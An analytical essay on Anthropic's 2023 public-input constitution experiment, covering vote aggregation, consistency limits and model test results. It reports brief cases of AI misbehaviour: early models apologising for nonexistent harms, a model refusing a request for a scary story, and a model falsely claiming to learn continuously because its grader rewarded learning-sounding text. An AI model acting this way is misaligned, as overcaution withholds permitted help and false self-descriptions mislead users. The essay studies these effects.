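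All three policies would probably have missed Anthropic's cut-off, since even 81% support in each of two groups gives a GAC of only 0.66. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Polis groups people by how they vote, which tends to bring out disagreement. Demographic groups may differ little. Support for a whole policy can also hide objections to a single clause. Still, the example suggests that the Public constitution omits divisive subjects partly because of the method used to produce it. Drafting a policy and then measuring support for it can cover subjects that ranking finished one-sentence rules leaves out.

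OpenAI handled disagreement differently in 2025, when it collected views from more than 1,000 people worldwide on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Where participants disagreed with the document, the company clarified the wording or turned the objection into a proposal for internal review. It adopted some changes, deferred others and set some aside because of principle or feasibility. These were mostly disagreements between the public and the company's text, which are easier to act on than a split within the public. OpenAI also kept the final decision. Votes decided more in the Anthropic experiment, but statements that missed the cut-off had no further review to consider why they failed or how to improve them.

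## Whether the agreed rules form one consistent set

Each statement in the Public constitution met the cut-off on its own, with support equivalent to about 85% in both opinion groups. But training used the whole list, and each person may reject a few statements, so it is possible that nobody accepts all of them. Popular statements can also contradict each other.

### From single rules to the whole list

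If 85% of people accept each of two rules, as few as 70% may accept both, because the 15% who don't accept the first may be different people from the 15% who don't accept the second. Each further rule can lower this minimum by up to 15 percentage points. With six rules, at least 10% of people must accept them all, but with seven it is possible that nobody does.

| Number of rules | Minimum share who accept them all, at 85% support for each | The same at 90% |
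|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 80% |
| 3 | 55% | 70% |
| 6 | 10% | 40% |
| 7 | 0% | 30% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 75 | 0% | 0% |

Suppose seven people vote on seven rules and each person rejects a different one. Six of the seven people, or 86%, support each rule, but nobody accepts all seven rules.

The minimum share of people who accept every rule can fall faster within a single opinion group. A rule could enter the constitution with 73% support in one group if everybody in the other group agreed with it. Four such rules with 73% support in the same group could leave nobody in that group who accepts all four.

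These are worst cases. If each of the 75 rules has 85% support, the best case is that the same 15% of people reject every rule and the other 85% accept them all. If each person's votes on different rules were unrelated, only about 1 person in 200,000 would accept the whole list. The real share is probably much higher, because someone who objects to one rule about objectivity is likely to object to another.

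Support for the included statements ranged from the equivalent of 85% in each group to about 98%. If support averaged 90%, the average person would accept 67 or 68 of the 75 principles and not accept the other seven or eight. This average doesn't depend on how the rejections are spread among people.

The votes are too sparse to show how many people would accept all the agreed rules. The typical participant voted on about an eighth of the 275 statements, probably including 10 to 20 of those behind the constitution. Anyone who voted on nearly all of those statements went far beyond the required 40 votes and was not typical. Nobody voted on the merged principles.

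Outsiders could still use the published data to count how many of the constitution's source statements each participant saw and how many of those they agreed with. If most people rejected none and a few rejected a lot, many participants might well accept the whole list, but if nearly everybody rejected one or two of the 15 or so they saw, hardly anyone would accept all of it.

A vote on the finished constitution would have been a simpler way to learn whether participants accepted it as a whole, but the published procedure has no such step. A person might dislike five principles and still accept the document as a reasonable compromise, as people often do with their country's constitution. Huang and colleagues cite a related argument by the philosopher Iason Gabriel that people who disagree about principles may accept the result of a fair process. They consider their method one approach to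 such a process, since every participant had an equal chance to contribute and vote. A final vote could also have shown whether participants found the process fair.

### Rankings that go round in a circle

A constitution for a chatbot also needs some way of deciding which principle gives way when two conflict. Asking the public to rank the principles seems the obvious solution, but a group of people with perfectly sensible rankings may not have a ranking as a group. The standard example is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician. Here is a version with three voters and three qualities of a chatbot:

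| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Helpfulness | Honesty | Kindness |
| Ben | Honesty | Kindness | Helpfulness |
| Cleo | Kindness | Helpfulness | Honesty |

Ana and Cleo put helpfulness above honesty, so helpfulness wins by two votes to one. Ana and Ben put honesty above kindness. But Ben and Cleo put kindness above helpfulness, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Whichever quality the chatbot puts first, two of the three voters would prefer the same alternative.

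The Anthropic vote could not have produced such a cycle, because participants did not rank anything. A person could agree that the AI should be helpful, honest and kind without saying which mattered most, so the absence of a cycle is not evidence that the public has a coherent order of priorities. Two seed statements compared values, but both compared the common good with individual liberty, and a cycle needs at least three options. Choices between pairs of statements, which the All Our Ideas tool collects, could have revealed a cycle.

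### Majorities that contradict themselves

Agree and Disagree votes can go wrong in a similar way when the statements are logically connected. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give the example of a company owned by its employees, who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do it if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Three of them vote as follows:

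| Employee | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each employee's views are consistent, because each thinks one of the three conditions is not met. The group's views are inconsistent, because a majority accepts each condition but everyone rejects the conclusion that follows from all three. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. It arises because each majority consists of different people, and here nobody belongs to all three majorities. The same problem arises with the seven people who each reject a different rule.

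Condorcet's cycle is a special case of inconsistent majority judgments, because a ranking such as "Honesty comes before kindness" is also a statement that people can accept or reject. *Scoring rules for judgment aggregation* describes cyclical majorities as another example of this inconsistency.

List and Pettit prove that no voting rule can remove the problem entirely if it must work for any combination of consistent individual views, give every person equal weight and treat all statements alike. When the statements have even simple logical connections, such a rule will sometimes produce a collective view that takes no side on some statement, contradicts itself or leaves out something that follows from it.

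The Anthropic experiment mostly did without the requirement to take a side on every statement, since the constitution left out those that fell short of the cut-off. List and Pettit see the appeal of requiring broad agreement, but they warn that the resulting gaps will seldom be harmless, because a group that acts only on such agreement can do very little.

### What a high quota guarantees

A higher threshold makes contradictions less likely, and Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, work out how high it must be. The answer depends on how many statements it takes to produce a contradiction. For example:

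- The AI should answer every question.
- The AI should never give an answer that could help a criminal.
- Some questions have only answers that could help a criminal.

Any two of these can be true together, but all three can't. Dietrich and List call such a set *minimal inconsistent*, because removing any one statement makes the rest consistent. If *z* is the size of the largest such set among the statements put to the vote, *n* the number of voters and *m* the number of votes a statement needs, the accepted statements are certain to be consistent only if

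$$\frac{m}{n}>1-\frac{1}{z}$$

Ruling out a contradiction between two statements requires a quota above 50%. The quota must exceed two thirds for three statements, 83.3% for six, and 85.7% for seven. A quota of 85% therefore rules out contradictions among up to six statements, but not among seven.

The reason is the arithmetic of joint acceptance. If 85% accept each of six statements, at least one person accepts all six. If that person's views are consistent, the six statements must be consistent too. With seven statements there may be no such person. The seven voters from the earlier example could each reject a different one of seven statements that contradict each other only when taken together. All seven would pass with 86% support, even though nobody contradicted themselves. (The actual cut-off applied to the product of the two groups' agreement rates, but the limit is still six, because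 a rule with less support in one group needed more in the other.)

Dietrich and List show that the same formula reproduces results from the 1970s on how large a majority must be to prevent cycles among a given number of options. If people had ranked six priorities and the team had placed one above another only when at least 85% agreed, no cycle could have occurred. But many pairs would then have had no winner, and the chatbot would still have lacked guidance on those conflicts.

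List and Pettit describe a stricter threshold that guarantees consistency whatever the logical connections between statements. With *k* statements, each must win a majority of more than (*k* − 1)/*k*, or over 99.6% for the 275 statements in the Anthropic vote. Even the most popular statement had the equivalent of only 98% in each group, so the constitution would have been empty. In practice, a much lower threshold would be enough, because most statements about chatbots have no strict logical connection to each other.

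The guarantee for six statements also assumes that every voter is consistent, but the experiment did little to help people be consistent, since they never had to compare a new statement with those they had already accepted. Someone who agreed with anything that sounded reasonable could easily have accepted two incompatible rules. If most participants did so, both rules could pass at any quota short of unanimity.

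A high quota can also make the constitution omit something that follows from its own rules. Suppose two rules each have 85% support and together imply a third. At least 70% of people support both rules and must accept the third if they are consistent, but 70% is below the cut-off. Dietrich and List prove that only a unanimity requirement rules out such gaps once more than two statements can combine into a contradiction. Even apart from the margin of error, then, a statement's absence from the constitution is weak evidence that the public rejected it.

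### Principles that pull against each other

Few of the 75 principles logically contradict each other, but two desirable qualities can favour different responses to the same request.

| Request | One principle favours | Another favours |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how burglars open a common lock | The answer that is "as helpful to the user as possible" | An answer that gives no advice on unlawful acts |
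| Talk frankly about a dangerous stunt | Going along with the conversation "without filter" | The answer that is "least harmful" |
| Write a horror story | The "most creative" response | The "least scary" response |
| Support my decision to stop taking my medicine | Respect for human autonomy | Not letting someone come to harm "through inaction" |

In each row, a reasonable person could accept both principles and still not know what the AI should do. For example, a locksmith's apprentice and a burglar might ask exactly the same question, and the list has no rule for how much benefit of the doubt the user deserves.

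If 85% of people accepted "without filter" and 85% accepted "least harmful", at least 70% accepted both, so the conflict between these principles can't simply be a split between people who want openness and people who want safety. People who accepted both might still disagree about the stunt, but votes on the separate principles can't show whether they do.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they included principles independently of each other, "leaving the question of trade-offs up to the model". They write that decisions about trade-offs will need much more human input and care.

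The researchers weighted all principles equally, but this doesn't make the trade-offs neutral, because a value that appears in many principles has more influence than one that appears in few. By the count of main themes given earlier, 21 principles are about avoiding harm and nine about plain helpfulness. If the grader drew principles evenly from the list, it would apply one about harm more than twice as often as one about helpfulness. Those numbers depend partly on how many different harms participants thought of and how the researchers merged their statements. Nobody voted for a ratio of 21 to nine. (Anthropic also trained both models on human judgements of helpfulness, so the final balance depended on more than the constitution.)

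List and Pettit describe two other ways for a group to deal with conflicting judgements. One is to give someone the authority to decide whenever a conflict arises. Leaving trade-offs to the model resembles this, but List and Pettit suggest letting members appeal against the decisions, and participants had no right to appeal.

The other approach is to settle some questions first and let the answers constrain the rest. A constitution could, for example, put the rule against helping with unlawful acts first and ask for as much helpfulness as that rule allows. This would make the model's behaviour easier to predict, but people must first agree on the order. The failed statements on the common good and liberty suggest that such agreement can be difficult to reach, and majority votes on the order of three or more principles could produce a cycle.

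### Common ground or a computed pattern

Huang and colleagues cite the high agreement with individual rules as evidence of common ground that might even transcend partisan divides. They find this agreement particularly noteworthy because participants had diverse backgrounds, and argue that low polarization makes subgroups less likely to reject the principles because they feel unrepresented.

People can have substantial common ground without anyone accepting all 75 principles. If average support is 90%, at least 80% of people must accept more than half of the list, because otherwise the average would be lower. The argument about subgroups is weaker because people may accept a rule in general and object when another rule takes priority over it. If the model usually puts avoiding harm first, a user who values openness may not feel represented, even though the constitution contains the words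 "without filter".

A more basic criticism is that Polis changes what "consensus" means. In *Computing consensus*, a linguistic anthropology article, Connor (2026) examines media coverage of Polis and public statements by its developers. Connor argues that they treat consensus as a pattern an algorithm can find in people's votes, whereas it has traditionally been something people achieve by talking to each other. On this view, Polis produces "illusions of consensus" because it takes statements out of context and plays down the political conflicts behind them.

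Connor's main example is Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association near Amsterdam and tried Polis once. He objected that the consensus statements it identified had "no substantive connections" with each other. His organisation stopped using Polis, partly over data protection concerns, and began developing an alternative.

De la Rive Box's objection fits the 2023 constitution well, although Connor does not discuss that constitution. The researchers selected each principle for its own score and never asked participants how the principles should work together. A group that had met to write a constitution would probably have noticed that openness can conflict with safety, and someone would have proposed a sentence about it.

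Other parts of the criticism apply less well to the constitution. Connor is especially concerned about experiments in which Polis' developers had Claude write statements likely to win agreement. Using data from a Polis conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, Claude produced general sentiments, such as that access to healthcare and economic opportunity "is important for any community". The constitution's principles, by contrast, came from statements that people wrote, though the researchers merged and reworded them.

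The Bowling Green data also show that votes on Polis can produce agreement on specific proposals. One of the statements with the highest ratio of agreement to disagreement was that the town should consider how new developments affect traffic, with 656 people for and 20 against. Others called for cheaper internet and for officials to abstain from votes on projects they had connections to. Residents had been asked what should change in their town, a question that invites concrete answers. The Anthropic participants had to propose rules for every conversation a chatbot might have, which helps explain vague principles like "most acceptable".

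The evidence that Polis' consensus is an illusion is also limited. Connor reports finding no other public criticism like de la Rive Box's, and some supporters of Polis agree that it should supplement discussion rather than replace it. Discussion doesn't guarantee agreement either. List and Pettit mention discussion as a possible way to bring views closer, but cite research that questions whether it does.

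Large majorities in both groups agreed with many of the same individual rules, so "consensus" is a fair word for those votes. It is misleading when applied to the constitution, because nobody agreed to the document as a whole or to a way of resolving conflicts between its rules. Huang and colleagues suggest letting participants deliberate in future experiments, which could produce a more considered public view. Deliberation would be most useful if participants started with pairs of popular principles that conflict and wrote down which should give way and when.

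## Whether agreement on rules carries over to a chatbot's answers

Participants in the 2023 vote judged written statements rather than a chatbot's answers. To link the statements to answers, Huang and colleagues trained a model on the Public constitution and compared it with one trained on the Standard constitution. Their tests show that the choice of constitution probably changed some answers, but provide much less evidence about whether the new answers were what participants wanted.

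### Two models with one difference

Both models were the size of Claude Instant, Anthropic's small, fast model of the time. In the blog post, Huang and colleagues explain that small models let them work quickly and stay within their computing budget. The two models had the same pre-training data, human judgements of helpfulness, prompts, training settings, number of steps and random seed. The researchers also tested the commercial Claude Instant 1.2, but only to check that their training had worked, because that model had product features the other two lacked.

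The design is clean, except that the researchers report scores for only one finished model of each kind. Two training runs with the same seed still diverge once their rewards differ, so even a trivial change to a constitution could shift the scores a little. Repeating each run with several seeds would show how large these accidental differences are.

The first attempts produced what the team called "annoying models" in the blog post. A user who typed "hey" might get an apology for earlier inappropriate and harmful responses, although there had been none. The preference model, which supplies the reward, had been trained on so many comparisons about harmlessness that it rewarded harmless answers far more than helpful ones. The team fixed this by giving those comparisons less weight, using human evaluations as a guide. The researchers thus decided how cautious the chatbot should be, a choice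 that affects nearly every conversation, without input from the participants.

### What the test scores show

| Test | What it measures | Public model | Standard model | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness | Which of two answers raters find more helpful (Elo) | 6 | 8 | 0 |
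| Harmlessness | Which of two answers raters find less harmful (Elo) | 0 | 22 | 0 |

The first two rows show that the public's rules did not make the model noticeably worse at answering exam questions or doing arithmetic. This matters to a developer, but it is not evidence that the model follows the rules.

Elo scores come from chess, where they predict how often one player beats another. Here, paid raters in the United States chatted with two models at once and picked the better response at each turn. The harmlessness result is the only one in the table that might be a real difference, and the published accounts disagree about it. The blog post reports no significant difference. In the later paper, Huang and colleagues call the Standard model's lead "only just statistically significant". (They also label the row "Harmfulness" in their table and conclude that people found the Standard model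 more *helpful*, which must be a slip.)

The disagreement matters little, because a lead of 22 Elo points means winning about 53% of comparisons. The researchers collected 500 comparisons for each pair of models. If those were independent, the margin of error would be about 3.6 percentage points, including the indirect evidence from each model's comparisons with Claude Instant. A three-point lead over an even split would fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Successive choices within one conversation are probably not independent, which would widen the margin.

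The Public and Standard models differed most clearly in social bias. BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, describes people in a situation and asks a question that the description doesn't answer, such as which of two people is bad with computers. A model shows bias if it picks whoever fits the stereotype instead of replying that it can't tell. The Public model had a lower bias score than the Standard model on all nine social dimensions tested, and a lower score than Claude Instant on six. In the blog post, the researchers describe the improvement as "clear but small".

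"Collective Constitutional AI" suggests that the principle on accessibility may explain the large drop in bias about disability. But the drop was also especially large for physical appearance, which no public principle mentions. The Standard constitution even has an explicit principle against stereotypes, which the Public one lacks. Perhaps the Public constitution's rule against giving information without high confidence taught the model to answer "I can't tell" more often. That habit could lower all nine bias scores at once, so the nine improvements are weaker evidence than nine independent ones would be.

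A later experiment found no such benefit. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Mistral-7B, another small model, on different constitutions. One constitution put much more emphasis on ethics and fairness, yet the two models' bias scores on ambiguous BBQ questions were almost identical, at 0.063 and 0.061. This suggests that fairer-sounding rules don't reliably lower the bias score, but it doesn't refute the 2023 result, because Bell and colleagues used other principles and a different training method.

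The last test, OpinionQA, compares a model's answers to Pew Research Center survey questions with those of Americans across the political spectrum. The Public model's answers matched those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, less closely than the other model's did, by two to three percentage points. Both models were slightly closer to liberals than to conservatives. Huang and colleagues believe the Public model scored lower because it refused to answer more often, usually saying that it preferred not to give subjective opinions.

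The model trained on the public's rules scored lower than the other model on resemblance to the public, which could be a sign that the training worked. Participants had asked for a chatbot that is unbiased and sticks to facts, and such a chatbot need not share their opinions. Scoring only the questions that both models answered would show whether refusals account for the whole gap between their scores.

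### Answers that nobody voted on

Huang and colleagues also publish 11 pairs of answers. Two of the researchers read both constitutions and wrote prompts to bring out differences between the models, so the pairs show what kinds of difference can occur, but not how often. Five are summarised here.

| Prompt | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Was the moon landing faked? | Said no and explained the evidence | Said it had no view on controversial claims |
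| Is climate change real? | Declined to judge, then reported the scientific consensus that it is real and caused by humans | Declined to judge |
| Tell me a very scary story about death | Refused | Told one |
| Should we ban dogfights to the death? | Said yes, because they are cruel | Declined to give advice |
| Are you able to learn new things? | Claimed to learn and improve continuously | Said that it could not |

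The Public model's answer about the moon landing is clearly more useful. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the public's emphasis on objectivity, which they take to favour science and evidence. That is one reasonable reading of the rules, but participants also supported presenting "all sides of a situation", and they never voted on whether a hoax theory counts as a side. They also didn't decide how to separate factual questions from political ones. The Public model answered the factual questions more readily and refused political ones more often, and it did some of both on climate change, which is a factual and a political topic.

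The difference may also come more from Anthropic's rules than from the public's. One Standard principle favours the response least likely to imply that the model has "preferences, feelings, opinions, or religious beliefs", or a human identity. A model trained on this could easily learn to say that it has no view on the moon landing. The Public constitution has no such principle, although 70% of voters agreed with the related seed statement that the AI shouldn't act as if it had a human identity. The Public model may therefore have stated a view partly because a fairly popular rule missed the cut-off. Training a third model on the Public constitution plus that principle would test this.

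A request for a scary story put the "least scary" response in conflict with the "most creative" one, and the model refused to write the story. Some people who supported the rule against scariness may have been picturing a menacing machine and might well have wanted the story.

The answer about learning is worse because it is misleading. Conversations with users did not make these models smarter, and the Standard model's answer was correct on this point. The Public model's claim that they did fits the principle of choosing the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". A grader that sees only two pieces of text can't reward actual learning, so it rewards the text that sounds more like learning. A rule near the bottom of the constitution apparently outweighed the much more popular rules about honesty. Huang and colleagues note only that the model agreed with its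 principle.

The researchers also asked both models directly whether they agreed with the principle against giving information without high confidence. The paper's main text quotes the Public model as agreeing that accurate information should be a high priority. The full answer, in the appendix, also includes a warning that withholding or qualifying information "simply due to lower confidence could limit transparency", which is an objection to the rule the model was supposed to endorse. Even full agreement would show only that the model can repeat a rule, which is no evidence that it follows the rule.

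### What the researchers did not measure

The main gap, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge, is that none of their tests was designed to measure whether a model adheres to its constitution. Measuring this would require prompts to which a particular principle applies and judges to decide which model's answer fits that principle better. If the Public model won far more often on principles found only in the Public constitution, that would be strong evidence that training had transmitted them.

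The choice of training prompts may have made this harder. A principle can influence training only if the prompts produce answers that differ in the relevant way. If no prompt is about disability, for example, the accessibility principle gives the grader little reason to prefer either answer. The researchers used the same prompts for both models, and in the blog post they call this "likely a mistake" because some public principles may not have been relevant to any of the prompts. They realised this too late to change the prompts. The small differences between the models could therefore understate the effect the public's rules would have with suitable prompts.

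Nobody asked the participants to judge the finished model, either, although the answers about the moon landing and the scary story would have been easy to show them. Workers from the platform Surge AI compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Agreement on goals, policies and answers

Later exercises asked people to judge different things. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* measured support for finished policies. In *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024), the public voted on goals and left the detailed rules to experts. Participants in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) ranked actual answers. Bell and colleagues asked people to compare whole constitutions. Because the percentages in the table measure different things, they can't be used to rank the exercises.

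| What people judged | Who judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Policies on medical advice, vaccines and wars (2023) | About 1,000 Americans for each policy | 75–81% supported each policy |
| Goals for answers about mental health (2024) | About 300 Americans in the final vote | 96–98% supported each set of goals |
| Four possible answers to each prompt (2025) | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | People's rankings matched a model applying OpenAI's rules about 80% of the time |
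| Two constitutions of ten principles each (2026) | 51 people | 80% personally preferred the same one |

The 2023 policies are the most encouraging evidence of common ground. At least 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported each one. The Anthropic experiment had no such direct test of agreement across party lines. Participants also learned about the subject and saw arguments for and against the policy before they voted. Support for individual clauses varied more, from 63% to 95%. But GPT-4 drafted the clauses from statements already chosen for their broad appeal, so the result shows that agreement is possible but doesn't show that it is typical.

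Konya and colleagues compare the 96–98% support they found for goals with the 76% support for an earlier policy, developed with a similar process, on how AI models should answer questions about mental health. They conclude that "agreeing on objectives is easier than agreeing on policies". They suggest this is because people who want the same outcome often disagree about what will bring it about. For example, two people may both want a chatbot to keep a suicidal user safe, while one expects a long supportive conversation to help and the other expects it to delay a call for help. Support for goals could also be higher simply because people have little reason to object to a worthy goal.

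Either explanation would account for the high agreement in the 2023 vote, where the rules were short and general. Some of that agreement would probably disappear if the rules became more specific. Konya and colleagues also object to vague principles, such as the public one about "the most good qualities".

In the proposed solution, seven mental health experts wrote rules to achieve the public's goals and rated how each rule would affect each goal. The score was the share of experts who thought the rule would help minus the share who thought it would hurt, so 1 would mean that all of them expected it to help. The average score was 0.35. The experts were often far from unanimous that a given rule would help achieve a goal, even though the public was almost unanimous about the goals themselves.

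The project included a check that the 2023 experiment lacked. A grader model scored 65 answers by the experts' rules, and the experts separately judged how well the same answers served the goals. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.84, where 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the rules captured the experts' judgement, though members of the public did not rate the answers.

OpenAI's exercise came closest to testing what people want a chatbot to say. Three of the four answers to each prompt were written to reflect different realistic opinions, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the company's Model Spec. The 80% is therefore agreement between people and a model's interpretation of OpenAI's rules. It does not show how often participants agreed with one another, which OpenAI leaves to future research. OpenAI also chose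 prompts because their ideal answers were debatable, so agreement on everyday questions could be higher.

How agreement varied by topic is more informative than the average. People's rankings fitted the rules especially well on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity, which are also prominent in the Public constitution. The rankings and the rules differed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. In the Anthropic vote, the seed statements on free speech and conspiracy theories had missed the cut-off. The areas of agreement and difficulty thus appear similar under two very different methods, although OpenAI's participants came from many countries and all had to read English.

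### Whole constitutions and single principles

Bell and colleagues most directly challenge the practice of judging a constitution one rule at a time. They built one constitution from people's reasons for preferring certain answers and their general descriptions of how AI should behave, and another only from which answers people preferred. Of the 51 people who saw both, 41 personally preferred the first and 10 the second. Forty chose the first when asked which should govern AI for the US population.

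Another 50 people rated individual principles from the two constitutions without seeing either document in full. They showed no significant difference between the constitutions in how much they agreed with the principles or how suitable they found them for the general population. Average agreement was above 4.4 out of 5 for both. Evidently, most people may reject a document in favor of an alternative even when nearly everyone likes its individual principles.

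Some of the contrast comes from the tasks, because a side-by-side choice can turn a mild preference into a large majority, while ratings near the top of a scale leave little room for differences. The samples were also small. Still, the results strengthen the case for letting participants vote on the finished Public constitution. In that vote, they could also have said whether they preferred it to the Standard one.

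Bell and colleagues also show why collecting choices between answers isn't enough. In one example, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers ask for clarification, and the annotator preferred the longer one. A researcher might infer a rule in favour of detail, but the annotator explained that the shorter answer sounded dismissive. An experiment on the moon-landing answers would therefore need to ask people why they chose one, because researchers could otherwise mistake a preference about tone for a rule about science.

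### Other samples, wider questions

Two larger data sets test the suggestion that public opinion on AI might transcend partisan divides, though neither covers how a chatbot should answer. *Understanding Americans’ Views on AI*, by Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill, used a newer version of Polis with over 1,000 Americans, balanced by race as well as by age, gender, income and region. Participants cast 87,317 votes on statements about AI in society, an average of 77 each, about twice as many as in the Anthropic vote.

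Polis again found two groups, of 773 and 273 people, and this time the researchers looked at who was in them. The share of Republicans was 12.7 percentage points higher in the smaller group, which was also more worried about government overreach. The larger group was more supportive of all kinds of regulation. Yet both groups supported labelling AI-made posts on social media and agreed that AI "must be regulated to prevent misuse". So the groups were partly partisan, and they could agree on a general statement about regulation while disagreeing about how much of it they wanted.

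Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025 and found a similar drop in support between general and specific questions. About 71% said that the government should have a role in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. But when asked about eight specific areas, majorities supported more than a minimal role only in privacy and child safety. The partisan gap on the general question was modest, and Anthropic found broad agreement on most of the other questions.

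### What Anthropic did with the results

In their December 2023 policy memo, Huang and colleagues distinguish the experimental Public model from the "in-production" Claude, which Anthropic was still training on its own constitution. The company reportedly took one idea into its products the next year, when it credited the research in its Claude 3 model card for a new principle on respect for disability rights. If so, Anthropic adopted a theme that had clear public support. The three statements behind the accessibility principle had all scored well above the cut-off, and in the 2025 survey, helping people with disabilities ranked second among 17 possible hopes for AI.

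Claude has had a very different constitution since January 2026. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) puts its length at more than 35,000 tokens (words or parts of words), whereas the Public constitution was a list of 75 short instructions. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* describes the document as the company's own vision for Claude's values and behaviour. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), customers can report answers that don't fit the document. These reports can help Anthropic find out whether Claude follows its constitution, but they are no substitute for asking the public what the constitution should contain.

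The new format would also make a vote like the one in 2023 harder to use. Anthropic argues that thoroughly explaining its reasons makes training more likely to cultivate good values. Participants in 2023 gave no reasons for their votes, so the votes could add a rule to such a document but not the explanation that is supposed to go with it.
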